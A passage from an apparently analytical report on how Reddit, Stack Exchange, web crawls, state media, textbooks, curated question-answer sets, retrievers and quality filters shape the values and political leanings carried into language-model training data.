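r/wallstreetbets is known for profane slang and risky trades. The same people were more polite and formal on r/stocks, and joked less. A forum's norms therefore don't just reflect who its members are, and a developer who collects comments from one forum gets the way people behave there.

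In the last row, people who commented on both r/republican and r/democrats wrote in much the same manner on each, though the two communities presumably disagree about a great deal. All six norms concern how people talk, so the method would not detect a difference in what they believe.

PrefPalette comes closer to measuring beliefs by adding ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and benevolence, to nine norms of style. The model learns how much weight to give each attribute when it predicts votes in a community. Verbosity and stimulation weighed most in r/AskHistorians. Sarcasm and directness weighed most in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following a bad order to the letter, and supportiveness weighed most in a forum for people raised by narcissists. But the 19 attributes together raised average accuracy only from 83.7 to 84.9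 per cent, so they explain little of the voting that the model could not already predict.

Norms also change over time, so the norms a corpus takes from a forum depend on the period it covers. In both party subreddits, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US election and then declined until 2023. PrefPalette's accuracy fell from 84.9 to 69.3 per cent when it was trained on votes from 2022 and tested on votes from January 2023.

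### Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange, one of the four collections that CRAFT searched, has stricter rules than most of Reddit. Its users close questions that mainly invite opinion, so "How do I document a loan to a relative?" would probably stay open, while "Should I lend my brother money?" might not. Newcomers must earn some reputation before they can vote, and the person asking can mark one answer as accepted. The site therefore supplies careful answers to practical questions, but its rules exclude many moral questions before anyone can vote on an answer.

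In *LIMA* (2023), an influential early test of how few examples SFT needs, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. They took highly rated answers and removed any that were in the first person, referred to other answers, or were very short or very long. They picked their Reddit examples by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often outscore serious ones. The first-person filter has much the same effect as the rating prompt in instruction backtranslation, since either would exclude an answer that begins "I lent my sister money in 2019."

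*SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor to SHP, combines 4.8 million preferences from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It turns votes on Reddit, an open forum, and votes on Stack Exchange, which has a reputation threshold, into the same kind of label, although different people cast them under different rules.

### Who posts and who judges on r/AmItheAsshole

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with a verdict, usually "Not the Asshole" (NTA) or "You're the Asshole" (YTA), and their reasons. The forum is a large source of moral judgements in ordinary language. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a dataset of over 7 million verdicts.

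Men outnumber women on Reddit as a whole, but women outnumber men among the users of this forum whose gender is known. Cannon, Crouse and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Downvote A\$\$\$\$\$\$!!*, looked at 989 of the top posts from one month and found that, among posters who gave their gender, women wrote more than twice as many as men. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified the age and gender of 105,376 users from their posts. Of these, 69 per cent were women, and half were born in 1998 or later. Women wrote 81 per cent of the 126,716 comments in the final analysis. This method cannot identify the age or gender of users who comment but never post. They make up about 70 per cent of the forum's users, so the age and gender of most people who give verdicts remain unknown.

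Sources differ on how a post's final verdict is decided. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) describes the community accepting the top-voted comment as its judgement, while *Morality in the mundane* (2023) describes a majority vote among commenters. These rules can produce different verdicts. If 60 commenters write NTA and 40 write YTA, but a funny YTA comment gets the most votes, the verdict is YTA under the first rule and NTA under the second. Under either rule, a dataset that records only one verdict per post loses the minority view.

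Popularity also affects which posters a dataset contains. Botzer and colleagues collected 1.26 million verdicts from posts with at least 50 comments, and NTA outnumbered YTA by about two to one. Among the top posts that Cannon and colleagues studied, the ratio was eight to one. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts comments and the second counts each post's final verdict, which would exaggerate any majority. But Botzer and colleagues also found that posts with a favourable verdict tended to score higher in ten other subreddits, where they used a classifier to infer the verdict from the top comment. A pipeline that starts from popular posts, as SHP does, may therefore collect mostly posters who were judged to be in the right, and give a model few examples of telling someone that they are wrong.

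In Cannon and colleagues' sample, men also received YTA verdicts more often than women (on 17.7 per cent of their posts, compared with 6.8 per cent). That could be prejudice, or men and women could be posting about different kinds of conflict. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) tried to separate the two explanations and found no bias against either gender.

Commenters seem to favour people like themselves. Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to give a favourable verdict to a poster of their own gender, after controlling for the topic of the post and other factors. The gap was 5.4 points when the other person in the conflict was of a different gender. Commenters close in age to the poster were also more lenient.

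These effects are small, but they don't cancel out, because most of the commenters are women. In Hou and colleagues' data, women wrote about 82 per cent of the comments on women's posts and 80 per cent of those on men's. By a rough calculation, an effect of 3.18 points would make verdicts about 2 points more favourable to the average woman than to the average man. That is much less than the 11-point gap between men's and women's posts in Cannon and colleagues' sample, so most of that gap probably has other causes. A model trained on the verdicts would learn the combined result without any record of who the commenters were.

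### Using the dilemmas without the votes

The strongest case for using forums is the questions they supply. People post because they need an answer, and anonymity makes them more willing to share a sensitive story. One poster in Cannon and colleagues' sample asked whether it was wrong not to give a promotion to a bully's mother, which a developer inventing test questions would be unlikely to think of. Threads also collect several people's answers to the same question, in everyday language. In Scruples, a dataset of 32,000 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 625,000 judgements, opinion was often divided. That could be useful to a developer who wants a model to reflect the fact that decent people disagree.

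The votes are harder to defend. Li and colleagues argue that they reveal preferences people hide from surveys. Asked to recommend something relaxing to watch, an annotator may pick *Planet Earth* because it sounds respectable, even if they would enjoy *Love Island* more. The argument is good for entertainment but weaker for moral questions, where the answer people would defend in public may be a better guide than the one they upvote in passing. Turning votes into pairs also discards most of the disagreement. A comment that wins by 56 to 55 gets the same label as one that wins by 310 to 55, unless the developer uses the score ratio that SHP also records.

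A dataset can take its dilemmas from a forum and its judgements from other people. *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were post titles from r/confessions and 30,000 were from r/AmItheAsshole, so Reddit supplied roughly 60 per cent. The rest came from a collection of short everyday stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Paid workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, each with an action and a judgement of it, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

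The workers received only the one-sentence situation, without the comments or votes. They could write several rules for one situation, including conflicting ones. When someone wanted to uninvite a former friend from a wedding, one rule was that withdrawing the invitation is reasonable, and another was that it is tacky. The workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. Together, the rules and estimates keep more of the disagreement than a single winning comment does.

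Reddit still has some influence on the result, because its users decided which situations came up and a title gives only the poster's side of the story. The workers also had instructions to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old, which probably favours simple, conventional rules over the more complicated reasons people give in a long thread.

Paying annotators also replaced Reddit's unknown voters with a much smaller group whose backgrounds are on record. The 137 workers judged an average of more than 2,000 rules each. Of these workers, 89 per cent were white, and 94 per cent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. When Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, women and people in more urban areas tended to expect wider agreement with a judgement than men and people in rural areas did.

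## Norms carried by web crawls, textbooks and curated question-answer sets

A subreddit has members, rules and votes, so a developer can ask whose approval its comments won, but a web crawl has no equivalent. A program downloads the pages it can reach, filters remove some of them, and news, sermons, shop listings and government statements end up in one corpus. Editors decide what belongs in textbooks and encyclopedias, and the makers of curated question-answer sets also write rules for what counts as a good answer. Pipelines already use all of these sources. CRAFT searches mainly the C4 crawl, SYNTH starts from Wikipedia, and ISARA takes its safety seeds from BeaverTails.

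### Political leaning in web crawls

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted political documents in the training data of three open model families: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They chose these families because their datasets barely overlap. They drew a uniform random sample from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics, then discarded anything not in English. The DPO data was small enough to process whole.

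Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one labelled it as left-leaning and the other as right-leaning, it got Gemma's label. The prompt described the two sides in American terms, with "estate tax" as a sign of the left and "death tax" as a sign of the right.

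| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 473,837 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 188,107 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pre-training | 194,335 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 174,849 | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, SFT | 144,927 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
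| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, DPO | 223,736 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though about 19 in 20 documents in the pre-training corpora are neutral. The two post-training sets contain less than half as much political text, but it is much more one-sided.

The classifiers' mistakes can skew these ratios. On 2,923 American news articles with human ratings, the classifiers found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, mostly because they classified left-leaning articles as neutral. On 145 political documents from a training corpus, they found 89 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 81 per cent of the left-leaning ones. If they also miss a larger share of left-leaning text elsewhere, the true imbalance is larger than the table shows.

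Neither test shows how often the classifiers mistake an ordinary web page for a political one. About two-fifths of the news articles were neutral, compared with 94 per cent of Dolma 3, and the second test contained no neutral documents. If 1 per cent of Dolma 3's neutral pages were wrongly given a political label, they would make up roughly a sixth of the 28,456 documents with such a label, and these errors could raise or lower the ratio.

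The team also checked the imbalance by counting pages from news outlets with a known political leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86 per cent of the matched pages in RefinedWeb, 85 per cent in Dolma 3 and 80 per cent in Dolmino 3. These shares only weakly confirm the imbalance, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the team's list lean left. If every outlet had contributed equally, the left-leaning share would still have been 79 per cent.

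A crawl's average slant may also be a poor guide to what a retriever returns from it. Left-leaning documents dealt more often with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws and Christianity, so queries about rents and gun laws would reach different parts of the same corpus. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports similar variation across 15 topics in C4, which leans strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion but is fairly balanced on economic topics. Using CRAFT to build examples about family life might therefore import more of a slant than using it to build examples about trade.

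### Matching models to crawls

To compare the datasets with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight broad policies. Support for four of them counts as left-leaning: a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. Support for the other four counts as right-leaning: free-market economics, tight public finances, restricted migration, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's stance on a policy is then

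$$S=\frac{s-o}{s+o}$$

where *s* is the number of supporting documents and *o* the number of opposing ones. With 60 documents in favour and 40 against, the stance is 0.2.

The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. Each model answered each of 72 versions of every statement 30 times, and the team scored how consistently it agreed or disagreed, again from −1 to 1. The models' answers and the datasets both mostly favored the four left-leaning policies and went against free-market economics, tight public finances and restricted migration. Both had weak or mixed leanings on law and order.

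Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is the best-known figure linking the politics of a corpus to those of a model, and it is easy to overinterpret.

The average covers seven pairs of model and dataset, but five of them are stages of OLMo 3, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. The correlation between Falcon2 and RefinedWeb was 0.88. Between Pythia and the Pile it was only 0.66, which is not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were unusable. Giving each model family equal weight lowers the average to about 0.82. Each correlation is calculated from just eight points, so the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

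Using four left-leaning and four right-leaning policies makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose a dataset's stances on the left-leaning policies are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a model's are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose also that each has the same numbers with a minus sign on the right-leaning policies. Within each group, the dataset and the model rank the policies in opposite order, yet the correlation is 0.73 because both lean left. Much of the 0.88 could come from that shared lean, with little agreement on particular issues.

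The datasets also resemble each other. The average correlation between the four pre-training corpora is 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and the Pile it is 0.997. When *A* correlates with *B* and *B* with *C*, the correlation between *A* and *C* cannot fall below

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

With Falcon2 as *A*, RefinedWeb as *B* and the Pile as *C*, the minimum is about 0.84. Falcon2's stances must match the Pile's better than Pythia's do, even though Pythia trained on the Pile and Falcon2 did not. A good match is therefore not enough to identify the corpus a model learned from.

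The same problem appears in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), in which Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared eight models with five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, they searched the corpora by keyword and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the Court's decision. OLMo-Instruct correlated at 0.63 with Dolma, its own pre-training corpus. But GPT-4o, Gemma and two Llama 3 models also correlated significantly with Dolma, and with two other crawl-based corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that did train on a version of OSCAR, did not correlate significantly with any of the three.

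Xu and colleagues also tested whether some matches were reliably better than others. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest public stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with the views of Democrats in a survey, a gap small enough to be noise. Models may differ too little for this kind of comparison. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), 32 models judged 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and their positions were closer together than those of the justices. All 32 were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, so almost any left-leaning corpus would match most of them.

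The 0.96 may be more useful than the 0.88 to a developer choosing a retrieval corpus, because it suggests that replacing one general crawl with another would rarely reverse the direction of the corpus's political stances. This is not very surprising, since RefinedWeb, much of Dolma 3 and part of the Pile come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strength of a stance can still change. RefinedWeb and the Pile differed significantly from both OLMo 3 corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics. All four are broad English-language collections, so their similarity is no reason to expect similar stances in a forum or in textbooks.

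OLMo 3 also shows why it is hard to tell which stage of training produced a stance. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, which could mean that the stance came from pre-training. But the SFT data leaned that way too, and more strongly. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can set a model's stances, and here its effect would be hard to separate from the crawl's.

### State media in crawls

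Governments publish large amounts of free text, often in several languages, and they have an interest in how readers see them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, the corpus that supplied most of the source pages for SynthQuestions, and its multilingual counterpart. The study identified the articles by matching web addresses against a database of state media, which covers both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

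Among the English articles, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent by mid-2025. Most of the recent jump came from publishers opting out of web crawling. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. When an independent broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, government-controlled outlets therefore make up more of the news that models train on.

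The figures depend partly on how the database labels each outlet. The team applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. Independent and controlled state media together made up only about 0.2 per cent of pages in the English crawl in 2025.

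A retrieval corpus can favour one country's account of a subject that its state media cover heavily. One comparison of English articles from state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets included 215,984 from Russia but only 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics to do with Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95 per cent of the factual statements. One Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed it. A retriever that searches this collection by topic would return the Russian version far more often.

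State media can make up a substantial share of the corpus in smaller languages. They supply 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets, which therefore account for about one Uyghur page in ten. In Belarusian, state media supply 7.8 per cent of pages, about 60 per cent of them from controlled outlets. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is almost the same, at 7.7 per cent, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters. A developer who checked only the total share of state media would miss this difference.

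Li and colleagues also put retrieved articles into the prompts of four older models, including GPT-4o, and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. State media made the English answers agree less with the answer key in half of the 16 settings, while Wikipedia articles made them agree more in seven of eight. The answer key came from Wikipedia, which partly explains this contrast. More tellingly, answers to the same question in different languages diverged most when the prompt contained only one country's English-language articles, which mainly address foreigners. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent. The experiment involved no training, but retrieved articles could influence a model that writes training examples from them in much the same way.

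Matching web addresses misses text that has spread to other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched the wording instead. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from an app that promotes official ideology, then searched for long overlaps in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, some 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so blocking every such site would leave most of this text in place.

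The team then tested what such text does to a model. They gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, further pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random documents from CulturaX, excluding anything in the other two sets

Each version then received the same standard post-training in English. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripting adds to it.

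One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random documents answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state media answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and others that share characters with simplified Chinese.

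This experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect than the crawl comparisons do, because the team changed only the documents and then measured an attitude. It doesn't test retrieval or rewriting, and it covers only one government. The 80 per cent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Still, the result is evidence that the choice of corpus matters. Two sets of articles about the same events can shift a model's attitude by different amounts, even though two general crawls may be nearly interchangeable. A retriever given a narrow query returns a narrow set of documents, which may affect a model more as the scripted news did than as a crawl would.

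Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this happening on a large scale. Waight and colleagues compared answers across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Cultural differences in the training text could explain some of this, and the companies do not disclose their training data.

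### Textbooks and encyclopedias

Textbook authors rarely argue for their values openly. In the invented textbook passage on lending to a brother, the author writes that "a household should compare the sum with its emergency savings". The "should" is a judgement, but the author doesn't present it as a personal view that a reader could dispute. The author also treats a family loan as a matter of household finance rather than of the duties between brothers.

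Researchers often study the values in textbooks by counting who appears and what they do. *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024) analysed 1,255 English-language school textbooks from 34 countries. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys. The books portrayed them as more passive, and were more likely to link them with the home and less likely to link them with work or achievement. Books from richer countries and from countries with more legal rights for women tended to include more female characters. *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (Liu, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 22 countries, including a tendency to mention men before women. The imbalance was smallest in the Latin countries, so the choice of textbooks would make some difference to the imbalance in a model's source text.

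Writing a history textbook also means choosing who counts as important. *Content Analysis of Textbooks via Natural Language Processing* examined 15 US history textbooks widely used in Texas between 2015 and 2017. Nearly all the famous people mentioned most often were white men, and the verbs used for Black people tended to imply little power or initiative. Hispanic pupils made up 52 per cent of enrolments in Texas schools, but according to Bunk's *Whose History?*, fewer than 0.25 per cent of the people named in the books were Hispanic.

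Such omissions are hard to detect in training data. A stance score is an average over the sentences in a text, so a book that leaves out a whole group can score as neutral towards it. Reviewing the generated examples one at a time wouldn't help, because each might be accurate and fair. A developer would need an outside standard, such as the enrolment figures, to notice that a group was missing.

Textbooks also reflect the time and place of the people who approved them. The Stanford Graduate School of Education gives the example of southern US schools in the mid-20th century, many of which taught that the Civil War was mainly about states' rights and not slavery. A corpus of older schoolbooks could include that claim, stated as plainly as the boiling point of water. Textbooks from different places in the same period can differ less than people expect. Anjali Adukia of the University of Chicago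 studied more than 260 textbooks from Texas and California, two states with opposed politics. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *What Textbooks Teach Us and What They Don't* reports that the books were fairly similar on average, though their religious content differed.

Wikipedia's many authors work under shared rules, including a policy of neutrality. That policy can stop an editor from praising or attacking someone, but it doesn't settle which facts belong where. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) describes a study of celebrities' Wikipedia articles in which Sun and Peng found that women's marriages appeared more often in connection with their careers, while men's marriages tended to be treated as part of their personal lives. Each sentence about a wedding could be true and neutral in tone, but a generator asked to summarise people's careers from such articles might still mention women's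 spouses more often than men's.

Li and colleagues treat Wikipedia as a single source, even though many people wrote it, because every article follows the same rules. This matters for SYNTH, whose pipeline expands each chosen segment a hundredfold. More examples from Wikipedia would add variety in wording, but probably little in what its editors consider relevant.

WikiHow, another collection that CRAFT searched, has a different built-in assumption. Its articles explain how to reach a goal and usually take the goal for granted. An article on getting a relative to repay a loan would cover reminders, payment plans and perhaps a letter, but would be less likely to discuss whether to forgive the debt. A model trained on such examples could become good at helping people do what they ask and poor at questioning their requests, which some developers would consider desirable.

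Pipelines that aim for high quality often give edited sources more weight than the open web. *HSS-Synth*, by Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), creates question-answer pairs on 14 subjects in the humanities and social sciences, including philosophy, politics and law. Before any filtering, it takes all the books, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles in a large corpus, but only a random 10 per cent of the crawled web pages. The team left out Stack Exchange as irrelevant to these subjects, although it has sites on philosophy and parenting.

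A model then rates the remaining documents on readability, applicability and "human touch", which includes emotion and depth of theme. A document needs full marks for readability but only a 3 for human touch, so a polished essay could pass without much feeling, but poor grammar would exclude even a moving account. The generator later receives the source document as input for each answer, so that the answer keeps the document's tone. This makes an editor's or author's outlook more likely to reach the training data. Peng and colleagues tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks of writing, emotional perception, knowledge and similar skills, but none measures the positions the models take on contested questions.

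The same gap exists for textbook-style data in general. The textbook studies measure bias in the books, but no known experiment has trained matched models on textbooks and on another source, then compared their values. It is also unclear how much a synthetic textbook would reflect its sources. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes cultural stereotyping and strong similarity among stories by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Fiction differs from teaching material, but a generator with similar tendencies could also show them in a textbook, whatever documents it had retrieved.

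### Curated question-answer sets

Some of a curated set's norms are explicit in the instructions given to annotators. For BeaverTails, a language model answered a large number of provocative questions, and paid workers checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. A pair counts as safe only if it raises no concern in any category. Most people would accept many of the categories, such as child abuse, terrorism, self-harm and privacy violation. Others need more interpretation, such as the one for controversial topics and politics, or "non-violent unethical behaviour", which leaves the workers to decide what is unethical.

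Placing politics on a list of harms is a political choice, though a common one among companies that want to avoid offence. Answers arguing for open borders and for closed borders could both count as risky, while a bland survey of opinions would count as safe. A model trained on the safe answers would learn to hedge. The tests that Ceron's team used might show that model as having no stance, even though it had learned a firm rule about when to give an opinion.

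The categories also don't cover many differences in values. None of the four invented answers about the brother's rent promotes violence, crime or hatred, so all four would probably count as safe. BeaverTails' rules limit which answers are acceptable, but the values expressed in the acceptable answers come from the model that wrote them.

TruthfulQA applies a different norm, under which a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world. Claims that hold only within a tradition or system of belief, such as astrology, count as false. Declining to comment counts as truthful. Each of the 817 questions has a "best" answer, some other true answers and some false ones. For a question about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the best answer is that nothing in particular happens.

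This is a reasonable standard for testing whether a model repeats falsehoods. But when the answers serve as seed examples, as they did in one of ISARA's experiments, a model might learn that the right response to a folk belief is a flat correction, even when someone wants to know what the belief means to the people who hold it. The answers also correct only the misconceptions that the researchers thought of.

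Even with a strict standard, people disagree about the answers. Outside researchers who checked samples of TruthfulQA differed from the reference answers on roughly 6 to 7 per cent of the questions, though some of those differences were probably the checkers' own mistakes. People disagree more on questions of judgement. Ceron and colleagues had two people label the stances of 200 documents under written guidelines. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two labellers' agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for tight public finances. The labeller with more experience in political science, who also co-wrote the study, settled the disputes. The finished dataset has a single label for each document and policy, so anyone who trains or tests a model on it inherits that person's decisions on the disputed labels.

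## How retrieval and quality filters change the mix of views

A pipeline uses only part of its corpus, so a developer who knew the exact balance of opinion in the corpus still could not predict the balance in the training data. The *K2-Horizon* pipeline, for instance, used too few questions to retrieve more than about 5 per cent of its documents. The mix of views in the retrieved documents depends on how likely the pipeline is to select each kind of document.

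### Shares and selection rates

Suppose that a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the relevant documents in a corpus express view *i*, and that the pipeline selects a fraction *r<sub>i</sub>* of them. The view's share of the selected documents is then

$$q_i=\frac{p_i r_i}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

where the sum covers every view in the corpus.

In a hypothetical corpus, 60 per cent of the documents about family loans advise against lending and 40 per cent advise in favour. If the retriever is 1.5 times as likely to return a document against lending as one in favour, the relative weights are 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 against and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 in favour, a split of about 69 to 31. If a quality filter is then 1.2 times as likely to keep the documents against lending, the split becomes about 73 to 27.

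A filter's effect on the balance between two views depends only on the ratio of the rates at which it keeps each view's documents. A filter that discards 99 per cent of the documents on both sides leaves the balance unchanged, while a much more lenient filter can shift it. These ratios multiply across steps, so five steps that each favour one view by a factor of 1.2 would turn an even split into about 71 to 29, though no single step would look badly biased.

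### How the query affects what comes back

In a pipeline like CRAFT, which also uses its seeds as queries, both the subject and the wording of a seed affect which views are retrieved. People who would give a brother the money may never call it a loan, so a query about "lending to family" could miss what they write and retrieve mostly text by people who think in terms of repayment.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such surface features affect retrieval scores. The researchers tested dense retrievers, which compare embeddings, on pairs of documents that differed in a single feature, using 250 queries for each test. Documents scored higher if they were short, mentioned the subject early, repeated its name, or spelled it exactly as the query did. For example, a page about the architect Seyhun scored lower when it spelled the name "Seyhoun".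 The researchers then paired documents that combined several of these features but lacked the answer with documents that had the answer buried in unrelated text. The document with the answer scored higher in less than 10 per cent of cases.

Such scoring probably puts personal accounts at a disadvantage. Someone describing a falling-out with a sister may take several paragraphs to reach the lesson, while a loan company's page is short and repeats "family loan" from the first line. Searching short passages, as the K2 Team did, should reduce the penalty for length but not for unusual wording. The retrievers in the study, such as Dragon+ and Contriever, are old, and the queries asked for facts, so the effect on opinions in a current pipeline could be quite different.

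In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) studied political viewpoint directly, testing five dense retrievers and BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The corpus contained about 17,000 news articles, grouped by story, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles in each group. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair about one aspect of one article. In one pair, the left-leaning query was whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning query was whether it would spread job losses unfairly.

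The team measured the political lean of the ten highest-ranked articles as

$$\text{lean}(q)=\frac{R-L}{10}$$

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles. The difference between a right-leaning query and its left-leaning partner can range from −2 to +2, and a retriever unaffected by the query's politics would average zero. All six retrievers returned results that leaned towards the side of the query, with average gaps between 0.023 and 0.045. That is equivalent to one left-leaning article giving way to a right-leaning one in every four to nine lists of ten.

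The gaps were larger for 2,552 real questions from r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives, ranging from 0.069 to 0.195 when counting only relevant articles. Two language models had inferred each poster's politics from the rest of the post. Most of the retrieved articles were off topic, though, and the gap across all ten articles was at most about 0.06. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different things, so the Reddit gaps reflect both viewpoint and topic.

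Partisan vocabulary explains only some of this. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for how partisan each query's words were, the gaps for the paired queries mostly remained. Across all ten articles, the adjusted Reddit gaps were small enough to be due to chance for two of the five dense retrievers.

These effects are smaller than the factor of 1.5 in the invented example. If a third of the retrieved articles are centrist, and left-leaning and right-leaning queries shift the results equally in opposite directions, the paired queries correspond to selection rates that differ by a factor of 1.04 to 1.07, and the Reddit questions to rates that differ by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. The shifts would roughly cancel out in a pipeline whose seeds came equally from both sides, but not if one like-minded group wrote all the seeds. A query that openly asked for one side's arguments would probably have a larger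 effect.

Dialect also affects retrieval. Tang and colleagues automatically rewrote 4,999 health questions from an online medical service to add features of African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They then tested how well each retriever found the original doctor's reply among 112,165 replies. They measured this by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right reply comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. The average score was 0.023 to 0.051 lower for the AAL versions. This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because the rewriting added some errors, but the gap also appeared in real questions. A seed written in AAL might therefore retrieve less relevant pages and lead to worse training examples, even if the corpus contained exactly the right pages.

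Slanted documents can also change what a model writes. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents, though their experiments did not build training data. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and many could not be answered from the information given. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary, when the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype.

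On gender questions of this kind, retrieving ten stereotyped documents raised the score for all 16 models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B went from −0.5 with no documents to 12.2. Documents that reversed the stereotypes lowered the score for 13 of the 16. The slant of the documents mattered more than the choice among three retrieval methods, but it mattered much less when the question contained enough information to settle the answer. Questions about values rarely contain such information, so retrieved documents may influence a generator writing advice in the same way. The effect might be weaker for a generator turning ordinary web pages into training examples, because this experiment used single-sentence documents, many of them blunt stereotypes, and multiple-choice answers.

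### How a filter defines quality

Many web corpora go through a quality filter before any retriever searches them. Developers commonly choose a reference set of text they consider good, train a small classifier to distinguish it from ordinary crawled pages, score every page in the crawl, and keep the highest-scoring fraction. The reference set therefore determines what counts as "quality". For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The filter for DCLM, a newer open corpus, used a set of instructions with answers and a collection of explanations from Reddit. Reddit users therefore influenced which pages both filters kept.

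The pages that survive need not look much like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

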